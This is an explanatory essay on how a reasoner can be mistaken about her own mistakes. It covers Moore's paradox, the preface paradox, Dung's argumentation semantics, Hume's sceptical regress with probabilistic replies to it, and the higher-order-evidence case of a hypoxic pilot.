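# Mistaken beliefs about one's own mistakes, and how a self-correcting reasoner can end the regress

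## What it means to be wrong about having been wrong

An error judgement is a reasoner's belief that she has made a mistake. She forms it with the same memory, attention and reasoning that she used the first time, so it may itself be mistaken, and so may any later judgement about it. The problem belongs mainly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, but psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have also encountered versions of it.

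A bookkeeper adds 17, 28, 36 and 45 and writes down 126. She looks at the page again and decides that she got the total wrong. A minute later she begins to doubt that decision, because she was tired and had only glanced at the column. If 126 was right, her decision was a false alarm, a judgement that she had made a mistake when she had not. Her belief about the total is an ordinary belief about numbers. Her decision that she got it wrong is a higher-order belief, meaning a belief about her own beliefs or reasoning, and her doubt about that decision is one level higher.

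### Truth errors and process errors

"Wrong" can mean two things here, and the chain of doubts unfolds quite differently depending on which one the reasoner means. A truth error is a false belief, while a process error is bad reasoning, whether or not the conclusion is true.

A process error can occur without a truth error, and vice versa. The column does come to 126. The units make 26, so she should write 6 and carry 2, and the tens make 10, which with the 2 gives 12. Suppose she carried 1 instead of 2 but also miscounted the tens as 11. She would still write 126, so she would have made a process error without a truth error. Now suppose she adds correctly, but a supplier misprinted one of the figures, and she concludes that the firm owes 126 pounds when it owes 136. Her belief about the debt is false, though her reasoning was fine. In the first case, if she thinks "I made a mistake", she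 is wrong about the total but right about the adding.

Errors about whether a claim is true cancel in pairs. Let p be the claim that a column of numbers adds up to 126, and suppose a reasoner thinks p is false. If that thought is false, p is true. If it is false that the thought is false, p is false after all. However many denials she makes in this way, the result is equivalent to p if their number is even and to not-p if it is odd. The only question is still whether the column adds up to 126, and she can check that by adding it again.

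Finding that a judgement about a process error was itself badly reasoned does not settle whether the error occurred. Suppose someone adds some figures and then concludes "I added badly" only because she is in a low mood. She may still have added badly, since bad reasoning can reach a true conclusion, and the total may be right or wrong. If she then asks whether she was fair to blame her mood for that conclusion, she is asking about another piece of thinking, done at another time, and the answer will not show how well she added. Each level therefore raises a new question, and this starts the regress, a chain in which each step calls for another of the same kind.

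An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes a sceptic who lists ordinary slips, such as transposing two digits in a telephone number, rather than appealing to dreams or demons. A person can check for any one of these slips but not for all of them, and every check has its own small chance of going wrong.

Such doubts often come from higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has reasoned rather than about the matter she reasoned about. If the bookkeeper learns that she slept for three hours last night, she gains evidence about how reliably she added 17, 28, 36 and 45, but not about their sum.

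### The mistake one cannot be making now

There is one judgement of error she cannot sensibly make, "I now believe that the total is 126, and it is not 126," even though it may well be true. A colleague could say the same about her and be right.

The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences of this sort in the 1940s, with the example of a man who says that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but does not believe that he did. Williams (2007), in *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief*, explains what is wrong with believing such a sentence, even without saying it. Believing a conjunction involves believing each of its parts, so if the bookkeeper believes the whole sentence, she believes that the total is not 126. If the sentence is also true, she believes that the total is 126, and her two beliefs contradict each other. If she does not believe that the total is 126, the sentence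 is false. No grounds could justify both of the contradictory beliefs, because whatever supports one counts against the other. She could see all this with a little reflection. Williams also considers versions with more levels, such as "p, and I believe that I believe that not-p". He finds them less absurd than the plain version, but thinks that adding further levels after that does not reduce the absurdity.

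The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* calls a specific present mistake a personal "blindspot", a consistent proposition that other people can believe but the person concerned cannot. The colleague's evidence can persuade the bookkeeper to stop believing 126, but it cannot persuade her that she currently believes it wrongly, because by then she has stopped believing it. She can still believe the past-tense version, "I believed it was 126, and it was not."

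Softening the doubt does not always make it coherent. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty that something is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* works through a modest doubt of this kind. Suppose the bookkeeper's credence that 126 is the right total is above 0.99, and she is certain that she has this credence. Out of humility, she would like to add a credence of more than 0.05 that she is highly confident of 126 and mistaken. Because she has no doubt that she is highly confident, her credence that the total is wrong must then also be above 0.05. Her credence that it is right would have to be below 0.95, so she cannot coherently add this doubt while keeping her credence above 0.99.

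The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga accept this and recommend that a person with evidence of her own unreliability should conclude that she *has been* unreliable and revise her belief accordingly. The entry objects that she would have no reason to revise it if only her former self was at fault. The objection seems weak in the bookkeeper's case, because her present belief rests on an earlier addition. If she did that addition badly, the belief is unsupported, however clearly she is thinking now. The objection is much stronger when a person is still impaired and the impairment affects the thinking she uses to correct for it.

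### One of these is wrong

A reasoner can also admit error without naming a present mistake, by saying that some member of a set of beliefs is wrong and leaving open which. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, took his example from a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics, whose preface thanks the author's colleagues and says that the remaining errors are not their fault. An author believes each statement in his book, or he would have taken it out. But if readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, he has good reason to think that this one contains mistakes too. Each of these beliefs looks reasonable, yet they cannot all be true.

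Credences make this somewhat less strange. Suppose the bookkeeper's ledger has a hundred totals, she has a credence of 0.99 in each, and errors in the totals are independent. Her credence that all hundred are right should then be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. She should be nearly sure of each total but still think the ledger probably contains an error. Makinson's puzzle doesn't depend on numbers, though, since his author simply believes each statement in the book and has learned from experience that some are probably wrong.

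Makinson tentatively answers that the example shows each of the author's beliefs to be rational, but not the set of them. He admits that this has an awkward consequence, since the author's beliefs taken together are not rational and the author ought to change some of them, but has no way to tell which. Others reject the principle of agglomeration, by which anyone who rationally believes p and rationally believes q may rationally believe "p and q". The logician Henry Kyburg had already rejected it because of a similar puzzle about lotteries. He allowed a reasonable person to hold beliefs that cannot all be true, as long as she never believes a single statement that contradicts itself.

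An older edition of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a student who must pick a hundred truths from a list of logical truths and contradictions. He believes each of his answers but, being modest, also believes that at least one of them is false. If one is false, he believes a contradiction, because every falsehood on the list is a contradiction. If none is false, his belief that at least one is false is itself a contradiction, because it denies a set of logical truths. Much the same is true of a bookkeeper who believes all her totals but expects an error somewhere in the ledger. A correct sum could not have come out otherwise, so she believes something impossible whether or not the ledger contains an error. She still seems more sensible than a colleague who expects no errors.

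If her admission covered everything she believes, it would verify itself, as Williams points out. If "at least one of my beliefs is false" were false, then none of her beliefs would be false, including that one, which is a contradiction. (If all her other beliefs are true, the sentence becomes a relative of the liar paradox, true only if it is false, but hardly anyone is in that position.) Her judgement about the ledger has no such guarantee, because it is not one of the hundred totals and is simply false if all hundred are right.

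She can therefore judge that she was wrong in what she used to believe, in how she reasoned, or in some unspecified item in a collection. The next question is how judging her reasoning to be wrong affects the belief she reached through it.

### Defeat and reinstatement

A doubt about how a belief was formed doesn't settle whether the belief is true, but it can remove the reason for holding it. Philosophers call a consideration that does this a defeater. If the bookkeeper remembers that the telephone rang while she was adding, she loses her reason to trust her total of 126, even though the call doesn't affect the sum of the four numbers. If she then realises that the telephone rang yesterday, she has defeated the defeater and may rely on her addition again. This recovery is called reinstatement.

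The computer scientist Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the pattern a mathematical form, which according to *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) still serves as the common core of formal work on argumentation. Dung starts from an old saying, that the one who has the last word laughs best. He ignores what the arguments contain and keeps only a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, so that the whole can be drawn as points joined by arrows. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and the set defends all its members. Dung then offers several readings of what a reasonable person may accept:

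- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is as large as it can be: anything added would spoil it.
- A stable extension contains no internal attacks and attacks every argument outside itself.
- The grounded extension is the cautious reading. In a finite graph one finds it by starting with nothing, accepting the arguments that nothing attacks, then accepting whatever those defend, and continuing until a round adds nothing new.

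That procedure stops at a fixed point, a value that a rule leaves unchanged. Here the rule is "take everything this set defends", and the grounded extension is the smallest set that the rule leaves unchanged.

The bookkeeper's thoughts can form a chain of four arguments, in which each argument after the first attacks the one before it. A0 is "the total is 126, because I added the column and got 126". A1 is "the telephone interrupted that addition". A2 is "that call came yesterday". A3 is "the call log shows a call at that hour this morning". The cautious procedure accepts A3 in the first round, because nothing attacks it. In the second round it accepts A1, because A3 attacks A1's only attacker, A2. It accepts nothing more, so the total has lost its support. If she had never looked at the call log, the procedure would have accepted A2 and then A0, and the total would have stood.

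In a chain that ends at An, an argument stands exactly when its distance from the last one is even. A3 therefore affects whether A0 stands without attacking it directly, and adding one more argument at the end would reverse the status of every argument already in the chain. Dung proves that whenever there is no infinite sequence of attacks, the grounded, preferred and stable readings all coincide in a single extension, so they agree on every finite chain.

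Even and odd matter again, but they mean something different here than they did for truth errors. If A0 is defeated, the bookkeeper has no standing reason to believe 126, even though it is the right answer. If A0 is reinstated, she has her reason back, but it may not be a good one. The procedure also accepts the last argument only because nothing attacks it, and often that argument is last only because somebody stopped looking for objections.

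### A chain with no last argument

If the doubt has no final step, A1 attacks A0, A2 attacks A1, and so on for every whole number. Each attack is an objection that the reasoning behind the previous argument was unsound.

The cautious procedure cannot accept a first argument, because every argument has an attacker and the empty set defends none of them. The empty set is therefore already a fixed point, so the grounded extension is empty. *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* cites a proof that infinite graphs, like finite ones, always have exactly one grounded extension, so the cautious reading always gives an answer, even when, as here, it accepts no arguments.

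The even-numbered arguments, A0, A2, A4 and so on, form a set that includes the total. Attacks run only between neighbours, so no member attacks another. A0's only attacker is A1, which A2 attacks, and each later member is defended in the same way. Because the set defends all its members and attacks every odd-numbered argument, it is both preferred and stable. The odd-numbered arguments also form a preferred and stable set, since A2 attacks A1 but A3 attacks A2, and so on, yet this set rejects the total.

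There is no third preferred extension. A set that contains A5 must also contain A7 to defend it against A6, then A9 to defend A7, and so on up. A set that mixed odd and even arguments would therefore eventually contain two neighbours, one attacking the other. Another of Dung's theorems shows that, for chains like this one, the cautious reading accepts exactly the arguments that all the preferred extensions share. The even and odd sets have no arguments in common, so the cautious reading accepts none.

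An endless chain of self-doubt does not refute the total of 126. The cautious reader accepts neither the total nor any objection to it. A bolder reader can keep the total or drop it with equal consistency, and the chain gives no reason to prefer either choice.

Two arguments that attack each other also produce this result, so it does not require infinitely many arguments. This happens when the bookkeeper distrusts her calculator because of her own sum and distrusts her own sum because of the calculator. Dung's example is a pair of arguments about Richard Nixon, one that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and the other that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. An argument that attacks itself is a more serious problem, because a graph that contains only that argument has no stable extension. An example is "All my reasoning today is worthless", which is itself part of today's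 reasoning.

### Harmless and vicious regresses

An infinite regress is not always a fault in a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines one as a series with a first member and no last, in which each member leads to the next. One of its harmless examples is that every natural number has a successor, which is another natural number. The claim that every event is caused by an earlier event also generates a regress, and this one counts against the claim because there is good evidence that time began a finite while ago. Whether a regress is a fault also depends on what the theory is meant to explain. Suppose someone explains "the apple is red" by saying that redness is bound to the apple, then explains that binding by a further binding, and so on. A person who did not understand what it is for a thing to have a property will learn nothing from this.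 But it may satisfy a person who only wanted to know what in the world makes such statements true, since one red apple can account for the whole series.

A regress is vicious if it prevents what it was meant to achieve. The bookkeeper's total generates a harmless regress. If the total is 126, it is true that the total is 126, true that this is true, and so on, but she doesn't have to do anything about any of these truths. Now suppose her employer forbids her to use a total until she has checked the reasoning behind it, and the same rule applies to the reasoning in each check. The checks were meant to give her a total she could use, but under this rule she will never have one. The same problem arises if she must correct her conclusion for every remaining chance of error and each correction takes new reasoning. If the employer had said only that any check may itself be checked, the series would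 be just as long but harmless, because she could use the total without finishing the series.

How repeated checks change a credence depends on the recurrence, which is the rule that gives each value in a sequence from the one before it. Three invented rules, each applied to a credence that starts at 1, show the possible differences. If each review replaces the credence with 1 minus its last value, the sequence runs 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles, like the verdict on A0 as the chain of arguments grows. If each review halves the credence and adds 0.4, the values run 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and approach 0.8, which is a fixed point because half of 0.8 plus 0.4 is 0.8. A bookkeeper who follows this rule can doubt herself for ever and still end up fairly confident. If each review leaves nine-tenths of the credence, the values sink towards 0. David Hume argued that reason, left to itself, would do something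 like this to every belief we have.

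## Hume's argument that repeated self-doubt destroys belief

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume begins with arithmetic. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. Anyone who finishes a calculation should therefore form a second judgement about how far to trust it, based on how often her reasoning has been right in the past. Hume treats reason as a cause that normally produces truth but that other causes can interfere with. So when the bookkeeper writes down 126, her belief that this is the total is only probable.

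He finds support for this in how people behave. A mathematician grows more confident each time he goes over a proof, and more confident still when his friends and then the learned world approve it. Merchants lay out their accounts to gain more security than the accountant's skill alone would give them. Hume argues that even short sums are not certain. A long addition is a series of short ones, and if we shorten it one number at a time, we find no point at which probability turns into certainty. Moreover, if every short addition were certain, the long total would be certain too. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, accepts the argument this far, though he notes that truths we grasp at once, without calculating, may not be open to slips of this kind.

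The regress starts when Hume applies the same treatment to probable beliefs. The bookkeeper's first judgement comes from the column of figures, and she must correct it by a judgement about her own understanding. Even the most sensible and experienced person remembers past errors and must expect more, so this correction lowers her confidence in 126. But her estimate of her own reliability is also a judgement that could be wrong, so she is rationally obliged to doubt it too. If she checks the estimate and decides it was fair, that decision is also only probable. According to Hume, it therefore weakens her belief in the total further, and a fourth doubt then weakens the decision. He thinks nothing finite can survive an endless decrease, however strong the belief was and however small each loss, so the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

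Hume did not accept this result in practice, and he doubted that anyone ever had. He says that nature makes us judge, just as it makes us breathe and feel. After the first two or three steps the mind is strained and its ideas are faint, so later doubts hardly affect belief, even though they follow the same principles as the earlier ones. He compares this to a tragic poet who makes his heroes witty in their misfortunes and fails to move the audience, because the effort of following the wit interferes with feeling. He concludes that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thinking, since the argument would have destroyed belief if it were only thinking.

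Hume also rejects the objection that if the sceptic's reasoning is strong, then reason has some authority, and if it is weak, it can do no harm. He replies that the sceptical argument gets its strength from reason, so it loses strength only as fast as it weakens reason. Both would decline together until neither was left, and by then every belief would be gone too. In his account, the chain of doubts ends because human attention gives out, and he insists that he can find no error in the argument, though his critics have found several.

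### Multiplying the doubts

On the simplest reading, each doubt multiplies the bookkeeper's credence by a number below 1. If she gives her addition a credence of 0.9, gives that estimate a credence of 0.9, and so on, her credence in the addition falls to about 0.35 after ten factors of 0.9 and below 0.1 after twenty-two.

Charles Sanders Peirce and W. V. O. Quine pointed out that an endless product of numbers below 1 need not reach 0. For example, take the factors 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, 24/25 and so on, each 1 minus one over a square number. The running products are 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and 3/5, and they approach 1/2. So endless doubts need not reduce a belief to 0 if they shrink fast enough. Robert Fogelin replies that Hume needs only a minimum chance of error that applies at every level. With a minimum of one in a million, the product does go to 0, although it would take about 693,000 reviews to halve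 a belief. Millican finds the reply reasonable, since nobody is likely to feel almost perfectly certain about an assessment of an assessment of her own reliability.

A more awkward problem is that a bookkeeper who multiplied her credence down to 0 would be convinced that the total is not 126, whereas a sceptic is supposed to have no opinion. Millican argues that Hume measures probability on a different scale, on which one subtracts the unfavourable cases from the favourable ones and divides by the total number of cases. A record of 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones scores 0.9 on this scale, an even split scores 0, and a record of only errors scores −1. The "extinction" of a belief is then a score of 0, which corresponds to an ordinary credence of 0.5.

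However, multiplying ordinary probabilities does not stop at 0.5. Millican contrasts a bet that pays only if every horse in a list wins its race with a message that passes through many hands. With enough horses, one should be nearly sure that the bet will lose, whereas with enough messengers, one should ignore the message, which may be true or false. Multiplication suits the bet, but the sceptic's conclusion requires a case like the message. Elsewhere in the *Treatise*, Hume mentions chains of historical testimony and refers forward to this argument, but he never shows that checking one's own reasoning resembles passing on a report.

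### The missing case

Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 also leaves out a possibility, because it counts only the case in which both the bookkeeper's total is right and her judgement that she added reliably is true. The total may be right even if that judgement is false, as when she carried the wrong figure and then miscounted the tens, and the two errors cancelled out. Her credence in the total should include both cases.

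Let p be her credence in a judgement such as "I added reliably". Let a be the probability that the claim it supports, here "the total is 126", is true if the judgement is true, and let b be the probability that the claim is true if the judgement is false. The claim can be true in two ways. The judgement is true and the claim with it, which has probability a·p, or the judgement is false and the claim is true anyway, which has probability b·(1 − p). The two cases exclude each other, so she adds them:

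p(next) = a·p + b·(1 − p)

Here "next" means one level closer to the total. To work out the combined effect of several doubts, she provisionally treats the highest judgement as certain and applies the rule once for each level on the way down. If a and b are the same at every level, adding another doubt at the top means applying the rule once more.

Take a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. With one level her credence in the total is 0.9. With two it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is 0.86, and with three it is 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14, which is 0.844. The losses are getting smaller. The credence is approaching a fixed point, where p = a·p + b·(1 − p). Rearranging gives p·(1 − a + b) = b, so the fixed point is

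b / (1 − a + b)

In this example the fixed point is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6. Each application of the rule multiplies the credence's distance from the fixed point by a − b, or 0.4, so the credence approaches it quickly. All the doubts after the first, however many there are, together lower the bookkeeper's credence by less than 0.07.

The fixed point does not depend on the credence at the top. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3 it is 0.6. If the bookkeeper starts from certainty, her credence in the total falls through 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 as she adds levels. If she starts with a credence of 0.5 in the highest judgement, it *rises* through 0.55, 0.575 and 0.5875 towards the same 0.6. Other choices of a and b lead to quite different results:

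| a | b | Credence at the top | Credence in the total as levels are added | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9, 0.86, 0.844 | 5/6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55, 0.575, 0.5875 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95, 0.905, 0.8645 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3, 0.65, 0.475 | about 0.533 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | none |

When b is 0, the second term vanishes and only multiplication is left, so the credence falls to 0 for any a below 1. But b = 0 means that a fault at any level makes the claim below it certainly false, which isn't true of sums, since even a careless bookkeeper gets some totals right.

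The fourth row comes closest to what Hume described. There b equals 1 − a, so the fixed point is exactly 0.5, the credence of someone with no opinion, unless a is 0 or 1. On the scale that Millican attributes to Hume, each step in this row multiplies the belief by 0.9, and the belief shrinks towards 0, as the *Treatise* describes. A yes-or-no message behaves the same way if each messenger has a 5 per cent chance of reversing it. The sceptical conclusion can therefore still follow after the correction, but only under a strong assumption. The bookkeeper would have to think that if she was wrong to call her addition reliable, the total has a 95 per cent chance of being wrong, which is much too harsh for most people who add four numbers.

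If b is greater than a, the credence alternately rises and falls. This happens when each judgement counts against the one below it, as "the telephone interrupted that addition" counts against the total. In the fifth row the swings get smaller and the credence settles. In the last row each judgement completely reverses the one below, so the credence alternates for ever.

The result rests on several assumptions. The numbers a and b can vary between levels, but the difference between them must not approach 1 too quickly, or the credence at the top never stops mattering. Each judgement must affect the total only through the judgement directly below it. The bookkeeper must also have some idea of a and b at every level, which is demanding. Millican raises this last point against David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg, the philosophers who proposed the correction. He grants that their formulae are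 true but sees no reason to think that anyone has the numbers to put into them at every level, or that climbing the levels would improve anyone's judgement. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest that what dwindles in the argument is the effect of each further doubt. Millican thinks this is hard to reconcile with the importance Hume gave the argument, and he is probably right, since nobody would despair of reason because later doubts made hardly any difference. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's correction of the mathematics is still sound, though.

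### Which way a doubt pushes, and how far

In *Skepticism about Reasoning*, Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) ask what a person has to know before a doubt about her reasoning can change her belief. They raise problems of relevance (why a doubt several levels up should affect the original belief), quantity (how much it should change that belief) and direction (why it should always lower her confidence).

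The philosopher John Vickers had tried to connect doubt and belief by a general rule. If someone believes a claim to degree p and also believes that her reason is weak, she should believe the claim to a degree lower than p. Roush and colleagues show that the rule contradicts itself when the claim is "my reason is weak". Supposing that claim to be true, her credence in it is 1, which is not lower than any p. They avoid the contradiction by replacing the general verdict on "reason" with assessments of particular pieces of reasoning. Each assessment bears on the belief through the two conditional probabilities a and b above. This deals with the problem of relevance and shows what information is needed for the other two problems.

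In one of their examples, a person starts with a credence of 0.9 in some claim. She then becomes only 80 per cent sure that she reasoned well, and she thinks her credence should have been 0.6 if she reasoned badly. Her new credence is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.84. In another example, she starts at 0.8 and becomes only 70 per cent sure that she reasoned well, but she thinks that any mistake would have made her too cautious and that her credence should then have been 0.95. Her new credence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.85, so doubting her reasoning has made her more confident of its conclusion.

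A familiar example of this second case is a student who knows that she tends to lose her nerve in examinations. When she discovers that nerves influenced her, she has good reason to raise her confidence. The thought "I may have made a mistake" doesn't show whether the mistake made her too confident or not confident enough, so she has to learn that from her record.

Roush and colleagues show that a principle Hume's defenders might appeal to, that one should always trust the output of imperfect reasoning a little less, counts against his argument. The bookkeeper's estimate of her own reliability lowered her confidence in 126. If she now trusts that estimate a little less, she should reverse part of that reduction and become more confident in 126. The next doubt would lower her confidence again. Where such a series ends depends on the sizes of the steps, which logic does not determine. The steady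 decline described in the *Treatise* is one possible outcome, but it requires that every suspected error be one of overconfidence and that the errors not shrink too fast.

According to Millican, several recent defenders have tried to avoid the problem of direction by reading the regress as a growing margin of error, a version that Roush and colleagues also work out. Someone is 95 per cent confident that the probability of a claim lies between 0.8 and 0.85. She then doubts the two endpoints, replaces each with a range, doubts the ends of the new ranges, and continues until she can say only that the probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1. That would be a loss of belief. But this version still leaves open how far the interval would change and in which direction. If each widening is half the size of the one before, the interval can stop well short of 0 and 1, and a review might equally show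 that the first interval was too wide.

Ressler (2007), in *Seven Theses Concerning Hume's Skepticism with Regard to Reason*, thinks that this line of criticism misreads the argument. In his view, the bookkeeper tries to confirm her total, then tries to confirm the confirmation, and so on, rather than questioning the number she chose for her reliability. She needs to know only that each attempt is less than certain, so it doesn't matter whether she set a probability too high or too low. Fogelin had objected that a doubt at one level might leave the probabilities at the other levels unchanged. Ressler answers that the levels form a chain of evidence, so a weakness anywhere in it eventually weakens the support for the total.

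He leaves open whether the total would lose all its support, and that is the difficulty with the defence. If the bookkeeper adds the column a second time and later decides that she did so carelessly, she loses only what the second addition gave her and is back where she was after the first. Her belief would fall further only if she had no right to it without a sound confirmation, and then that requirement would cause the fall, whatever the probabilities are.

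### Whether reason obliges us to go on

The most common objection to the regress, which goes back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, is that the bookkeeper should become more confident of her total if she examines her estimate of her reliability and finds it correct. Hume says that even a favourable verdict must weaken the belief, because the verdict is only probable, and he gives no further argument. Millican thinks the objection shows that Hume's argument is incomplete but does not refute it. He himself objects to an earlier step, the claim that reason obliges us to keep assessing our assessments.

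He asks us to imagine a man who has solved a quadratic equation and will lose 1,000 dollars if his answer is wrong. If the man is worried, he should put the answer back into the equation or solve it by another method. Reflecting on his abilities in general will not help him find the solution. But if someone offers to insure him against a mistake, he has a reason to ask how reliable he is. If his past record shows that he gets 95 per cent of such equations right, a fair price for the insurance is 50 dollars. If he worries that the 95 per cent figure may be wrong, he should go back to his records and count again.

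Millican does allow for a case in which a further level would help. The man might have estimated his reliability many times before and learned from an independent source that his estimates were always 3 points too high. He should then lower his estimate from 95 to 92 per cent, which raises the fair price to 80 dollars. But he can do this only because he has a record of past estimates. The correction changes the price but not his solution, since an answer with a 92 per cent chance of being right is still far better than any alternative. Hardly anybody has such a record for levels above this one, so an assessment there would be speculation, and Millican sees no reason why speculation should override a calculation that the man has practised for years.

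He adds that people tend to get worse at reflection as it becomes more abstract, and that reflecting on a skill can harm it. A chess player who broods over his past endgames while the clock is running will probably play the current one worse. We therefore have to learn from experience whether higher reflection helps. Hume himself started from the idea that we should judge our faculties by their record, and by that standard a method that makes people give up conclusions they get right nine times in ten is very bad.

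Some of Hume's defenders insist that a reasoner is obliged to keep assessing her own assessments. Ted Morris, whom Millican quotes at length, says that stopping after the first assessment is "sheer dogmatism" unless somebody can show that assessments at that stage are infallible. Henry Allison argues similarly that a fully responsible but fallible reasoner has no principled place to stop. They are right that no level is free from error, but they still need to show that a chance of error always obliges a person to make a further assessment, even if she has nothing to base it on. One could answer that her ignorance about the higher levels is a reason to be less confident, but then the problem of direction returns, because ignorance does not indicate that her confidence was too high.

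David Owen, another defender, reads the argument as describing what would happen in the mind, not what we are obliged to do. On his reading, a belief loses its force and vivacity as the doubts accumulate, and may stop being a belief. Millican replies that the argument would be false as a psychological prediction, because most people feel no pull towards endless doubt, and the *Treatise* itself says so.

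A third group reads the regress as a reduction to absurdity, in which Hume shows what would follow if belief were a purely intellectual act and then rejects that idea. Ressler accepts this reading. When Hume says he can find no error in the argument, Ressler takes him to mean that it contains none if belief is purely intellectual. This fits the text fairly well, since Hume's conclusion about feeling and thinking comes immediately afterwards. Millican agrees that a rival theory of belief is a likely target but denies that this rescues the argument. Our failure to give up our beliefs counts against the rival theory only if that theory would require us to give them up, which it would do only if the regress were sound. Millican seems right, because the reading changes the argument's purpose without repairing its steps.

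Hume left the regress argument out when he restated his philosophy in 1748, in the book now known as the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. There he recommends reviewing one's conclusions often and examining their consequences, which means rechecking the reasoning without assessing each assessment in turn. Millican conjectures that Hume tried to illustrate the regress argument with examples, as he did with most arguments in the later book, but could not. The conjecture is plausible, but Hume never explained the omission, and many scholars attribute the differences between the two books to his wish to shorten and simplify.

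### Probabilities of probabilities

The statistician L. J. Savage, who helped found the modern theory of subjective probability in the 1950s, distrusted attaching probabilities to probabilities. A person who is unsure what her credence should be might assign a probability to each candidate. But she can then average the candidates, weighted by those probabilities, into a single number to use as her credence, so she has gained nothing from the second layer. And if uncertainty about the first probabilities requires a second layer, uncertainty about the second seems to require a third, and so on.

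Savage thought averaging made the extra layers pointless, but it also offers a reply to his worry about their number. Suppose the bookkeeper has a credence of 0.6 that she gets 95 per cent of her totals right and a credence of 0.4 that she gets only 80 per cent right. The average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.89. Suppose she is also unsure about these weights and thinks they are just as likely to be the other way round, which would give 0.86. Averaging again gives 0.875. However many layers she adds, she can reduce them to one number, and that number is all she needs if she only has to decide whether to pay a bill based on this total. Averaging also doesn't lower the number by itself. If she replaces a flat 0.9 with an even split between 0.85 and 0.95, the average is still 0.9.

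Roush and colleagues obtain a similar result with a recalibration rule, under which a person replaces her credence with the success rate she believes such credences have. The rule returns an ordinary credence in the original claim, so she can apply it repeatedly without needing more than two layers at once.

A single number does lose some information. If the bookkeeper knew for certain that she got 87.5 per cent of her totals right, finding a mistake in another total would not affect her confidence in this one. But if 87.5 per cent is the average of two accuracy rates she considers equally likely, 95 and 80 per cent, the mistake makes the lower rate four times as likely as the higher one, and her confidence drops to 83 per cent. The layers of doubt affect how she should respond to new evidence, even if they make no difference to what she should do now.

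The reply also assumes that she does the averaging correctly. She has to list the possibilities, weigh them, multiply and add, which are the operations she has begun to doubt. If she adds 0.57 and 0.32 and writes 0.79, she will trust the wrong number, and averaging the layers will not reveal the slip. She could average again to include the possibility of such a slip, but that would require another sum, so at every stage her single number comes from a calculation she has not yet checked.

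Standard probability theory rules out this doubt because its axioms require a credence of 1 in every truth of arithmetic. Roush and colleagues note that the philosopher Ian Hacking devised looser axioms that allow a reasonable person to be unsure of such truths. He argued that only a bookmaker who knew more logic than she did could exploit her with bets, and that rationality cannot require her to be safe from people who know more. The looser axioms don't guarantee that she will average correctly, though. Satisfying the standard axioms would guarantee this, but it would also require her to be certain from the start that 17, 28, 36 and 45 add up to 126.

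## A pilot who learns that her reasoning may be impaired

The bookkeeper's only reason to doubt her averaging was that people sometimes add badly. A pilot at high altitude can have a much more specific reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges and maps support one answer to degree 0.99, but she has to calculate to find out which. She calculates correctly and concludes that she has enough. Then she checks her altitude and realises that she is at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

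Her altitude is higher-order evidence about that calculation, and it differs from an ordinary defeater. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall loses her reason to think the wall is red, as would anyone else who learned about the lamp, but she can still see that she responded sensibly to how the wall looked. Aisha has to wonder whether her readings ever supported her conclusion, though a colleague on the ground who worked from the same readings would have no reason to doubt it.

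Some philosophers think Aisha should lower her confidence to 0.5. Others think she should stay confident and dismiss the worry. Still others think she should stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence.

### Matching confidence to reliability

David Christensen, Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz defend versions of the view that Aisha should lower her confidence. In Roger White's simple formulation, a person's confidence in her conclusion should equal the reliability she would have expected of herself beforehand, which is 0.5 for Aisha.

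The best argument for this view is that, without it, she could use her calculation to dismiss the warning. She could reason that she has enough fuel, that this is what she concluded, and that the altitude has therefore not affected her. A pilot who had got the answer wrong could reason the same way with equal conviction. To rule this out, defenders of the view adopt a principle of independence, which requires a person to set aside the suspect reasoning when she judges how far to trust it.

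They also argue that it would be reckless for Aisha to head out over the Pacific. This argument is weaker than it looks. Even if she were 99% confident that she had enough fuel, she might have to turn back, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of running out over the ocean is a bad gamble.

The main drawback is that she has to ignore good evidence. Suppose her readings do entail that she has enough fuel. Rationality seems to require people to believe what their evidence entails, and learning her altitude doesn't change what her readings entail. She is then required to believe that she has enough fuel and also, because of the hypoxia, to suspend judgement. Christensen accepts that these requirements conflict. He thinks Aisha has no fully rational response, but that lowering her confidence is the best one available.

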